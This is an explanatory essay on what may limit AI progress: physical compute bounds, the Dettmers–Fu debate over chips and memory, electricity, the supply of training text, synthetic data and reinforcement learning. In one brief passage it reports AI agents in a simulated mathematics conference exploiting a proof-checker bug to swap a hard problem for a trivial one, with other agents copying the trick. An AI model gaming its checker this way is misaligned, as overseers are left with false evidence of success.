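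100 × 3,000 = 300,000

which is about 5.5 orders of magnitude. Forethought rounds this down to 5.

The 100-fold increase depends on how much electricity AI uses now. If AI already used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, as Nachtrieb and Smith estimate, its share could grow only 20-fold before reaching 30 per cent. That would lower the result by 0.7 orders of magnitude.

Increasing energy use 3,000-fold is much further from anything people could do soon, because it would mean capturing more than a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Typical solar panels turn about a fifth of the light that hits them into electricity, so they couldn't supply that much even if they covered every continent and ocean. Panels covering 1 per cent of the Earth's surface, about half the area of China, would supply at most 17 times present energy use. If energy use grew 17-fold and AI's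 share of it still grew 100-fold, computing could expand about 1,700 times, or 3.2 orders of magnitude. This practical limit removes more than two orders of magnitude from the room left, though the physical limit stays the same.

The last 9 orders of magnitude would require surrounding the Sun with solar collectors to capture all the light it emits. The Sun's total output is about 6 billion times the energy that Forethought allows for on Earth, so Forethought's billionfold increase is a somewhat cautious estimate of what is physically possible.

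### What would 12 orders of magnitude buy?

The most important objection to all these totals is that they measure effective compute rather than capability. Even if software could improve by 12 orders of magnitude, the resulting systems might be enormously more capable or only somewhat better. In a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, that improvement would remove about 75 per cent of the avoidable prediction error. Whether the remaining quarter matters depends on the task. In noughts and crosses, for example, the improvement would change nothing because perfect play is already possible.

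Davidson and colleagues use earlier models to convert the totals into capability. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced about one jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continued, software could provide about 4 more such jumps, better chips another 2, and more chips between 2 and 5. Two past jumps are not much evidence for so many future ones. Davidson and Houlden also assume that compute will keep improving capability as it has, but they say this may be too optimistic because developers might have to use much of that compute to create good training data. They add that it could be too pessimistic if someone found an architecture that made better use of compute.

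Figures from OpenAI show that one measure of progress can stay almost flat while models become more capable. The company published how well its models predict text after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the result barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before answering. Pretraining has improved substantially since then. The measurements are somewhat uncertain, partly because OpenAI had little text to test the models on.

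Effective compute is supposed to include improvements from those later stages, measured by how much extra compute would have had the same effect. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that selected techniques of this kind are equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much compute. But if a technique lets a model do something that no amount of ordinary pretraining would have achieved, there is no equivalent amount of compute.

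Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, accept that software has a limit, because a fixed set of chips can run only a finite, though enormous, number of programs, and one of those must be the best. They also accept that lower limits may exist and that progress could slow long before reaching them. But they see no good reason to think the limit is only slightly above the first AI systems that can replace human researchers. They point out that human abilities vary widely, that societies still gain from larger populations and more specialisation, and that those first systems will probably need far more computation to learn than a person does.

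The last of these reasons is weaker if evolution counts as part of human training. The others don't depend on that, and they make it unlikely that software would stop improving just as it reached the human level. But we can't infer from them whether the remaining room is 4 orders of magnitude or 14.

Davidson and Houlden's model shows how progress can slow while the limit is still far away. It uses a number r, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Their median estimate is that r starts at 1.2, and they assume that it falls steadily to zero at the limit. It would then drop below 1 one-sixth of the way there, so if the limit were 11 orders of magnitude away, progress would begin to slow after about 2. They warn that the assumption of a steady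 decline could easily be wrong, since research might become much harder early on or stay productive until software was within one order of magnitude of the limit.

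## Chips, memory and electricity

Physics may leave AI room to improve by many orders of magnitude, but developers could still run short of better chips or electricity within a few years. Dettmers argued in December 2025 that this is about to happen. Later that month the computer scientist Dan Fu replied in an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Dettmers is known for methods of running large models on cheaper chips, and Fu leads the team at the cloud company Together AI that writes low-level programs for AI chips.

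### Dettmers's argument

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers starts from the fact that a computer has to bring numbers together before it can combine them. Thanks to smaller transistors, arithmetic now takes very few resources, but the numbers still have to travel. He says the resources needed to move them grow with the square of the distance. The delay along a bare wire does grow this way, because doubling the wire's length doubles both its resistance and its capacitance. But engineers place amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay roughly proportional to the distance, so his rule somewhat overstates the problem.

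Larger memories are slower because some of their contents must be further away. A typical processor keeps tens of kilobytes beside each core and can fetch a number from there in about 4 clock cycles. Fetching a number from the tens of megabytes elsewhere on the chip takes 40 cycles or more, although both memories use the same kind of transistor. Dettmers says memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. Manufacturers could easily add more arithmetic circuits, but they couldn't supply those circuits with numbers quickly enough.

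The rest of his argument goes roughly like this:

1. The transformer combines nearby information and gathers distant information about as cheaply as physics allows, so new architectures won't help much.
2. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from one-off features such as 16-bit arithmetic, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, faster memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. No more features like these are left.
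3. Engineers can still improve the way chips work together in a rack, but those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.
4. Steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to provide them at a roughly steady cost, and now the cost itself has to grow exponentially.
5. So scaling has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

To see how much the fourth step depends on the second, suppose each equal improvement in a model takes ten times as much computation as the last, and the first costs $1 billion. If chips provide ten times as much computation per dollar with each new improvement, every improvement costs $1 billion. If computation per dollar stays the same, the second costs $10 billion, the third $100 billion and the fourth $1 trillion.

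The limit Dettmers describes combines a paradigm limit on today's chips with a practical limit on money, though he calls it physical. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was that silicon could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than the H100, and the Landauer limit is much further away. Dettmers also doesn't calculate how close the transformer is to the physical optimum.

He doesn't expect superintelligence to help, because it would need resources to improve itself and would face the same rising costs. He thinks it couldn't do much to speed up the development, manufacture and testing of new memory chips.

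### One multiplication against one fetch

The H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, according to Baseten's *GPU Architecture Generations*. An 8-bit number occupies one byte, so

1,979 / 3.35 = about 590 operations for every number fetched

When a language model writes a fragment of text for one user, it uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition. The chip could do 590 operations in the time it takes to fetch that parameter, so its arithmetic circuits are busy 0.3 per cent of the time.

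A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. The chip has to read all 70 gigabytes for each fragment of text it generates, which takes about 21 thousandths of a second, while the arithmetic takes 0.07 thousandths. Making the arithmetic ten times faster would therefore save almost no time, but doubling the memory speed would let the model write almost twice as quickly. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but reads 4.8 trillion bytes a second from memory, so in this example it could generate text about 43 per cent faster.

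The usual remedy is to serve many users at once, so that the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for all of them. Web Directions' *Reiner Pope* sets out this calculation. With about 300 users, the H100's arithmetic would take as long as its fetching. But the model also stores intermediate results for each conversation, which the chip has to fetch separately for each user and which would soon fill the remaining 10 gigabytes. Large companies therefore spread a model over many chips, and the connections between racks become a new bottleneck. Dettmers points out that this arrangement is cheap only with many users, which gives the biggest AI companies an advantage for now.

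Slow memory is less of a problem in training, because the chips process millions of fragments of text together and use each parameter many times. Moving results between chips is harder.

### Did GPUs peak in 2018?

The claim that GPUs peaked around 2018 is easier to test at a fixed precision, so the following table compares three of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16 bits. All three have fast memory beside the processor and circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers, so neither feature was new after 2018. The prices are approximate.

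| Chip | Operations per second | Bytes fetched per second | Price | Operations per second per dollar | Bytes per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 trillion | 0.9 trillion | $10,000 | 12.5 billion | 90 million |
| H100 (2022) | 989 trillion | 3.35 trillion | $30,000 | 33 billion | 112 million |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 trillion | 8 trillion | $35,000 | 64 billion | 229 million |

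Arithmetic per dollar grew about fivefold in seven years, or 26 per cent a year, so GPUs did not peak in 2018. Lower precision added another factor of four, because the B200 can do four times as many operations at 4 bits as at 16. This part of the gain is a one-off, because only two more halvings are left before each number is a single bit.

The memory column supports Dettmers's argument better. Memory bandwidth per dollar rose by only about a quarter in the five years between the V100 and the H100. A company running memory-limited models would have gained little per dollar except from lower precision, which also reduces the number of bytes to fetch. The B200 then roughly doubled bandwidth per dollar.

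*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) also supports part of his account. It describes specialised features, such as 16-bit units, as a way to keep improving performance "at least temporarily" after the older kind of progress in chips had slowed.

Chips have continued to improve since the B200. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, its successor, the B300, is more than 50 per cent faster at 4-bit calculations. Nvidia began shipping the generation after that, Rubin, in August 2026, and lists its memory speed as 22 trillion bytes a second, nearly three times the B200's. Dettmers had allowed for better memory, but an improvement of this size is hard to reconcile with his claim that we have seen the last significant generation of GPUs. How much Rubin improves performance per dollar depends on its price.

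Nvidia claims much faster gains. Sequoia Capital, introducing an interview with Nvidia's chief technology officer, Michael Kagan, reports that whole AI systems improve tenfold every year. A whole system can improve faster than a chip because it may contain more chips, use lower precision or run better software. Nvidia has an obvious interest in the claim, and tenfold a year would mean a factor of 10 million over the seven years in the table.

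### Fu's reply

Fu accepts that hardware imposes constraints, but thinks AI is far from reaching them. His three main reasons in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) are that developers use only a small part of their chips' capacity, that today's models were built on older hardware, and that current models are already useful for difficult work.

The first reason concerns model FLOP utilisation, which *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* defines as the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a model uses. Fu says leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often reach only about 20 per cent, and that inference is often below 10 per cent.

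We can check the figure for DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per fragment, so the total is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reported 2.66 million hours of chip time for this, on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. That comes to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is 17 per cent of its peak speed at 8-bit precision or 35 per cent of its peak at 16-bit. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits and some at higher precision, so the 17 per cent figure understates how efficiently it used the chips.

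Raising utilisation from 20 to 40 per cent would double the useful computation from the same chips. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so the gain would equal six months of growth. Going from 20 per cent to perfect utilisation would equal about 14 months. Higher utilisation is a one-off gain, like the ones Dettmers lists, so it can't sustain growth for long.

In theory, inference has more room to improve, but its low utilisation is largely due to the memory bottleneck. The arithmetic circuits are idle while data is fetched from memory. To use them more, programmers have to change the calculation so that it needs fewer fetches.

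Software can sometimes reduce the time chips spend moving data to and from memory. Fu helped to develop FlashAttention, a method for the step in which a transformer compares each fragment of text with the others. With 8,000 fragments, the comparisons form a table of 64 million numbers, and older programs wrote the whole table to main memory and read it back. FlashAttention processes the table in blocks small enough to stay in the fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits. It does slightly more arithmetic but gives the same answer several times faster. In another method, speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few words and the large model checks them all in one pass, so it uses each parameter several times per fetch.

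Fu hopes people will design models, programs and chips together to find more improvements like these. The chip analyst Dylan Patel argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that many twofold gains of this sort can multiply to a hundredfold gain. That takes between six and seven doublings, which must not overlap. If one method has already halved the number of fetches, another that avoids the same fetches adds nothing.

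Fu's second reason is that finished models are a lagging indicator, since they are released months or years after the chips they were trained on. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 2,048 chips for less than two months. A cluster of 100,000 B200s would have 49 times as many chips, each about 2.3 times as fast. At the same utilisation, it could do about 110 times as much computation in the same period, or roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

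This is a huge increase for DeepSeek, but the estimate for Grok 4, released five months before the exchange, was already slightly higher at 5 × 10^26. The argument is therefore weaker for the richest companies, which had trained on very large clusters of older chips. For them, new hardware would bring a benefit closer to the two- or threefold difference between chip generations, plus any gain from building larger clusters.

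### Where they agree

The two men discussed their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). According to the episode's outline, they agreed that AI's effects depend on how widely people put it to good use. Both thought that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, were already valuable to people who managed them well. Fu said that agents could now help write the low-level GPU programs he works on, which he considered an especially hard test. That same month, Dettmers (2026) wrote that agents should produce more than 90 per cent of code and text.

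Dettmers and Fu disagree partly about what AGI means. Dettmers thinks it should include physical work, and he expects robots to progress slowly because physical-world data is expensive to collect. He does not claim that AI is useless or has stopped being useful in new ways. Fu is mainly defending the prospect of generally useful AI, so a system that did most office work but couldn't mend a roof might satisfy him but would not satisfy Dettmers.

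The podcast's list of developments to watch in 2026 includes more varied hardware, small specialised models and alternatives to the classic transformer. One alternative, the state-space model, compresses earlier text into a summary of fixed size, so it fetches less from memory than a transformer does when the text is long. Dettmers's essay had predicted minimal gains from such changes, but better software could disprove this part of his argument without any new chips.

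### How large training runs have become

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Grok 4, released 28 months later, took 25 times as much, which is almost exactly fourfold growth a year. If Nesov's guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a leading 2026 model is right, growth since Grok 4 has been a little slower, but the uncertainty in both figures is larger than the difference.

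Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, forecast that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Fourfold growth from Nesov's figure would reach that level in early 2030, so the forecast remains plausible. Even if such a run is feasible, companies may prefer to use their chips for reinforcement learning or for serving customers.

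Electricity was the tightest constraint that Epoch AI found. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained in 2024 with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and 27 megawatts of power. A run of 2 × 10^29 would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the speed, and training to last three times as long. These multiply to 24, so the power needed would be

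27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 = about 5,600 megawatts

or 5.6 gigawatts. Dettmers's view of chips matters a great deal here. Without the fourfold gain in efficiency, the same run would need about 22 gigawatts. That is roughly 4 per cent of average electricity use in the United States, compared with about 1 per cent for 5.6 gigawatts. The B200 has already delivered some of the gain, since it does about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100.

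Epoch AI expected that a single site might have between 1 and 5 gigawatts of power by 2030. In September 2026 it ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, which almost reaches the lower end of that range more than three years early. If each B200 chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site of that size could run about 470,000 of them. At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, they would do about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, about seven times the estimated training compute for Grok 4. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would still be about 50 times larger.

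Epoch AI estimated that between 2 and 45 gigawatts might be available to a company that spread one training run over several sites. Physics allows people to generate that much, but new power lines and gas turbines have long waiting lists, and a site that is ready two years late still holds up training.

### Delays inside a training run

Adding chips doesn't always make training faster, because the chips have to wait for one another's results. Training processes one batch of text per step, and a step can't start until the previous one has updated the parameters. Within a step, the network's layers run in order, and the chips exchange results at each layer. Each exchange takes some minimum time, however many chips there are.

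Suppose a network has 100 layers, each layer needs 4 exchanges per step, and each exchange takes 10 millionths of a second. One step then takes at least 4 thousandths of a second, even if the arithmetic is instantaneous, so a 100-day run can complete at most about 2 billion steps. With 4 million fragments of text in each batch, the network could train on at most 9 × 10^15 fragments. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 fragments per parameter, the run would use about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

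Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) made a far more detailed calculation for Epoch AI in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*. They also put the absolute limit for a three-month training run with present technology at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. They expected utilisation to start falling at a much smaller scale, about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, because each chip's share of the work becomes so small that moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. They thought developers might reach this scale in about three years.

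No known training run has come close enough to test either figure. Fourfold growth from Nesov's guess for 2026 would reach 2 × 10^28 in about 2028. The limits could also rise. Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, although beyond some size the extra text adds little because it mostly leads to the same adjustments. A network with fewer, wider layers would need fewer exchanges. The limits affect reinforcement learning less, since thousands of copies of a model can attempt tasks separately and only occasionally have to share what they have learned.

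### Memory chips and money

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis also singled out two manufacturing bottlenecks: the packaging that joins processors to their memory, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Just three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory, and each gigabyte takes about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. New memory factories take years to build, and as the three companies moved production towards AI, memory of all kinds became scarce and its price rose steeply in late 2025.

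In *The best model for your team?*, an interview from early 2026, Dettmers said that people had recently come to see memory as the bottleneck, and then silicon in general. He expected the price of using AI to fall a little further and then perhaps rise, because demand would grow faster than supply. His own use of AI was doubling about every 10 days. That rate can't have lasted long, since it would multiply his use by about 100 billion in a year, but it shows how quickly a shortage could develop if many people discovered similar uses.

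Spending has also grown quickly. The Financial Times put capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $410 billion in 2025 and their planned spending for 2026 at about $725 billion, an increase of 77 per cent. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Much of the money goes into AI data centres, but the totals include other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Another four years of 77 per cent growth would bring the total to about $7 trillion in 2030, or roughly 6 per cent of today's world economy. Investors are unlikely to pay that unless AI earns enormous sums, so growth in spending will probably have to slow within a few years. Training compute would then keep growing fourfold a year only if chips and utilisation improved faster than they have, or companies devoted a larger share of their chips to training.

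Dettmers thinks spending could stop paying off even sooner. Better software might let small developers match the leaders with far fewer chips, as he believes the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai came close to doing. Other firms might learn to run freely available models as cheaply as the leading companies run their own. Either change would make AI cheaper but reduce the value of the largest data centres. Investors might then stop paying for new ones even while the technology was still improving.

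### Dettmers's two years

Dettmers's longer estimate runs to December 2027, and less than half of that time has passed. His prediction that scaling would become more expensive has held up well so far, given the growth in spending and the shortage of memory. His prediction about chips has held up less well, since Rubin is a substantial improvement where he says chips are weakest, and capability scores have continued to rise in 2026.

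Those scores don't refute him, because he expected another year or two of progress and because better training methods can raise them without more computation. Rubin's price relative to its speed at fixed precision would be clearer evidence. So would whether the largest training runs of 2027 are several times larger than those of 2026 and produce clearly better models. If training runs stop growing because investors lose patience, Dettmers would be roughly right about the date, but the limit would be practical and might disappear once AI earned more.

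## The supply of training data

Even a company with enough chips and electricity needs something to train its models on. So far that has mostly been text that people wrote, and people write new text much more slowly than companies build data centres. The argument that data will therefore stop AI from improving is short:

1. Language models improve when developers train them on more data.
2. The stock of human text is finite and grows slowly.
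3. So the models will stop improving once developers have used all of it.

Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) is an imaginary debate between a believer in scaling and a sceptic. The sceptic assumes that an AI able to write a good scientific paper would take 10^35 FLOP to train, and says that training it would require 100,000 times more data than developers seem to have. The sceptic complains that people hear "five orders of magnitude" and imagine they need only five times more data, a gap that a few tricks could close.

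### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of the stock comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?* They count it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A token is about 0.8 English words on average. They estimated that Google's index covers 250 billion web pages, and used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to work out that a page contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so

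250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes / 4 bytes per token = about 440 trillion tokens

Each of these figures is uncertain, and a simulation that allowed for this gave a central estimate of 510 trillion.

| Source | Trillions of tokens | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Web pages in search indexes | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| All online text, including private posts and messages | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
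| Images, converted to tokens | 300 | not estimated |
| Video, converted to tokens | 1,350 | not estimated |

Much of the web is junk or duplicates. Villalobos and colleagues judged that between 10 and 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, is good enough to use. They based this on experiments in which researchers filtered web text and trained models on what was left. Developers can also train on the same text several times. With both adjustments, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, equivalent to using a fifth of the 510 trillion three times.

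To estimate when developers will need that much, they combined two forecasts. One simply continued the past growth of training sets, about 2.4 times a year. The other started from training compute. With 6 FLOP per parameter per token and the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens D for a run of C FLOP is

D = √(20 C / 6)

Data therefore has to double only each time compute quadruples. A training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens. The combined forecast is that training runs will reach the limit of the stock in 2028, and Epoch AI gives an 80 per cent chance that this happens between 2026 and 2032. If developers train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla ratio implies, which makes the models cheaper to run, they would reach the limit about a year earlier.

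By the same formula, training with the 10^35 FLOP that Patel's sceptic assumes would require about 6 × 10^17 tokens, or 2,000 times the effective stock. That is a smaller shortage than he feared, but still too large for undiscovered text to fill. Using private posts and messages would seriously violate privacy and, because demand grows so quickly, would postpone the problem by only about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

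Published training sets have grown more slowly than the forecast since 2024. According to Epoch AI's records, Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 and 30 trillion for Llama 4 a year later. The Chinese company Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3 that same month. If the largest sets had grown 2.4 times a year, they would have reached about 85 trillion tokens by April 2026. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for DeepSeek's largest model, and two Korean models described in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) used 20 trillion and 12.5 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their figures, so the true maximum may be much higher.

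One possible reason for the slowdown is that easily available text is running out. If 10 to 40 per cent of Common Crawl is usable, it contains 13 to 52 trillion good tokens, and the largest published datasets are within that range. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes Elon Musk's claim that AI companies have exhausted all human data. Musk was wrong if "all" includes everything online, but he may have been nearly right about the useful data that anyone can download. The shortage is much worse for most languages. Korean, for example, accounts for only 0.8 per cent of indexed web content, which would be about 4 trillion tokens before filtering.

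### Using the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in 2023 and found that repeated text was nearly as good as new text for up to about four passes. Further passes helped less and less. Their fitted formula implied that repetition could at best make a training set worth 3 to 15 times as much new text. Villalobos and colleagues used 5 as their upper limit because reaching 15 would waste a great deal of compute.

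In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked what developers could do if compute were unlimited and only data were scarce. They noted that compute for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by about 3 per cent. To simulate a future shortage of data, they limited themselves to 200 million tokens and tried various ways of training models on them.

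The usual method soon failed because models with too many passes or parameters overfitted, which means they memorised accidental details of the training text and became worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff's formula doesn't predict this, because it assumes extra passes never do harm.

Kim and colleagues fixed the problem with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step so that the model keeps only what the data repeatedly support. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Larger models then always did better, and their prediction error followed

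error = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the 3.43 that an infinitely large one would reach.

Kim and colleagues got the loss below 3.43 by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Each model picks up different patterns from the same text, so the average is better than any one of them. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough to beat the infinitely large single model. Using larger models and more of them gave the best result, and the usual method would have needed 5.17 times as much data to match it. Users don't have to run all the models, because one small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83 per cent of the benefit.

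*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) also finds that averaging models can reduce error only to a certain limit. The error above that limit is roughly inversely proportional to the number of models, so averaging eight models removes about seven-eighths of it, and adding a thousand more can remove only the remaining eighth.

It is uncertain how well these results apply to real training runs, because the experiments used 200 million tokens, about 165,000 times fewer than DeepSeek used. Kim and colleagues predict that the advantage will persist with more data, but this is an extrapolation. If the advantage does persist, a 5.17-fold gain would cover slightly less than two years of growth in training sets at the old rate. Like better chip utilisation, this is a useful gain that can be made only once.

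### Text written by models

Models can write almost unlimited amounts of text. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day. A year of that output would exceed DeepSeek's whole training set. One worry is that a model trained on its own output would learn only its own mistakes.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that training language models on other models' output can badly degrade them. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this model collapse. It happens partly because rare facts disappear from the training data. If one sentence in a thousand mentions an unusual fact and the model writes a thousand sentences, there is a 37 per cent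 chance that none of them mentions it, in which case the next model can't learn it from them.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that nobody has to throw the original text away. When they kept the real data and added each generation's output to it, the models didn't collapse. They also worked out a simple mathematical case, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If e is the error after the first round, then after n rounds

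- replacing the data each time gives an error of e × n
- adding to the data gives e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n^2), which never exceeds about 1.65 e

After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times as large in one case and less than twice as large in the other. In the second case, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its mistakes matter less.

Developers do keep their real data, so collapse is a poor reason to expect progress to stop. But the models in this simple case still don't get any better. Synthetic data can improve a model only if something makes the data better than what the model would normally write. Genewein and colleagues suggest spending extra compute on each answer, for example by letting the model search through many attempts, and then training the next model to produce the improved answer straight away. AlphaZero learned board games this way, using search to find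 better moves than its network would have chosen and then training the network on those moves. The method depends on being able to tell which attempts are better, which in a board game can be determined from the rules.

### Practice on tasks with a checker

Reinforcement learning uses the same idea for mathematics and programming. If a model solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts, a thousand attempts produce about ten correct solutions. Training on those might raise the success rate to ten in 100 and later to 90. Patel's believer described this in 2023 and pointed out that the model can then move on to longer problems. If the model succeeded only once in a billion attempts, it would almost never produce a correct solution to train on. So developers still need human text to get the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds.

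*DeepSeek-V4* describes how DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, including mathematics, coding and work as an agent. The company trained each specialist on good examples from its field and then with reinforcement learning. Finally, it trained a single model to answer questions the way the relevant specialist would.

This supply of data has no obvious end, since a computer can generate new arithmetic problems or programming exercises indefinitely. The attempts all require compute, and the main weakness is that somebody or something has to mark them. Suppose a model needs a million attempts to master a skill. If a program can test each attempt in ten seconds, a thousand computers can mark them all in under three hours. If the skill is running a business and each attempt takes a year, the developer would need to have the model run a million businesses for a year each.

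The same difficulty affects agents that learn by acting in the world. Villalobos and colleagues think that AI will eventually have to learn from experiments and observations to go beyond what people know. In software this can be quick, because an agent can try an action, see what happens and start again. Outside software, the agent has to wait for each experiment to finish. Simulations help where they are accurate enough, but nobody can yet simulate how a new drug will affect a patient over ten years, for example.

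Even automatic checkers make mistakes, and training encourages models to exploit them. These mistakes matter more as developers base more practice on a checker. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference at which AI agents tried to prove difficult conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents soon copied the trick, although some objected and organised a boycott.

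### Does practice carry over?

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that the shortage of practice will keep AI from becoming superintelligent in most fields soon, even if AI takes over AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practising them.
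2. AI companies lack the data for practising most tasks. They have a lot of writing about how to negotiate or run a company, but few records of every step of somebody doing it.
3. More efficient learning doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist.
4. AI systems can't simulate the missing practice, because they can't mark attempts at a task they don't understand, and because some answers, such as what customers will buy, don't exist until the customers choose.
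5. So AI has to learn most tasks through use in the real economy, which is slow.

Reed compares current AI training to teaching AlphaZero chess from commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the code people put online is the work itself. But even programming tests can mislead. Reed says human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark.

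How much a shortage of training data matters depends on how far practice at one task improves performance on others. If learning to prove theorems also made a model a better negotiator, a shortage of recorded negotiations would hardly matter. Patel's believer cites one example of such transfer, that training on code makes language models reason better in ordinary language. People also manage many things they have never practised. Most founders raising money for a company are doing it for the first time, and they rely on what they have learned from other conversations.

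AI companies' behavior suggests that their models transfer skills less well. Reed reports that Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI, has an engineer spend about a week on each task to correct a single observed failure. It would be strange to spend money this way if training on mathematics and code also produced general ability. DeepSeek's decision to train specialists suggests the same, though it may have been made for convenience. The gap Naam calculated between hours on benchmarks and minutes in real work at Google and OpenAI also fits Reed's view, as does METR's failure to find any useful evaluation designed by AI. None of this is a controlled experiment on transfer. A good one would train two copies of a model, give only one of them extra practice on checkable problems, and have experts compare their work on tasks without a checker.

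Reed's third step is his weakest. Few tasks have no relevant data at all, because most work shares parts with other work. A more efficient learner would get more out of those shared parts, so better learning methods could help a great deal. Reed does address the suggestion that AI could invent a superb learning method in a data centre and then learn everything else once deployed. He replies that comparing learning methods would require testing them on a wide range of real problems.

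Reed doesn't rule out superintelligence, but he thinks it will have to come through wide use. A commenter on the essay objected that companies will keep deploying AI anyway, starting with the easiest industries, and that the data will accumulate as they do. If so, Reed has described a delay whose length depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI and share their records.

### Why children need so much less

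By Patel's figures, models train on at least 50,000 times as much language data as adults encounter, and the gap is wider for children. Children can hold a conversation long before the age of ten, yet a child who hears 20,000 words a day, a generous estimate, hears about 73 million words by that age, or some 90 million tokens. DeepSeek trained its largest model on 33 trillion tokens, about 360,000 times as many.

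The comparison still leaves out children's other senses, their inherited biases and the model's wider knowledge. Patel's believer adds that much of what a model reads is irrelevant, such as pages from online shops. But together these factors would have to explain a gap of more than five orders of magnitude. Kim and colleagues' 5.17-fold gain would close only 0.7 of those orders.

People draw opposite conclusions from the gap. *But won't we run out of data*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, argues that learning from so little data must be possible, since people do it, and that a shortage will delay AI companies only until they invent more efficient methods. Patel's sceptic takes the gap as a sign that language models are not really generalising. If a model has read as much as a person could take in over 20,000 years and still reasons badly,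 he says, two billion years' worth may not be enough either.

Both can be right, since today's methods may lack something that people have and that engineers could build. We can't tell from the gap how long it will take to find what is missing. Reed doubts that developers have made much progress so far, and cites researchers who credit most of the recent gains to better data and little to better learning methods. Until recently, developers had little reason to look for better methods because they could get more text almost for free.

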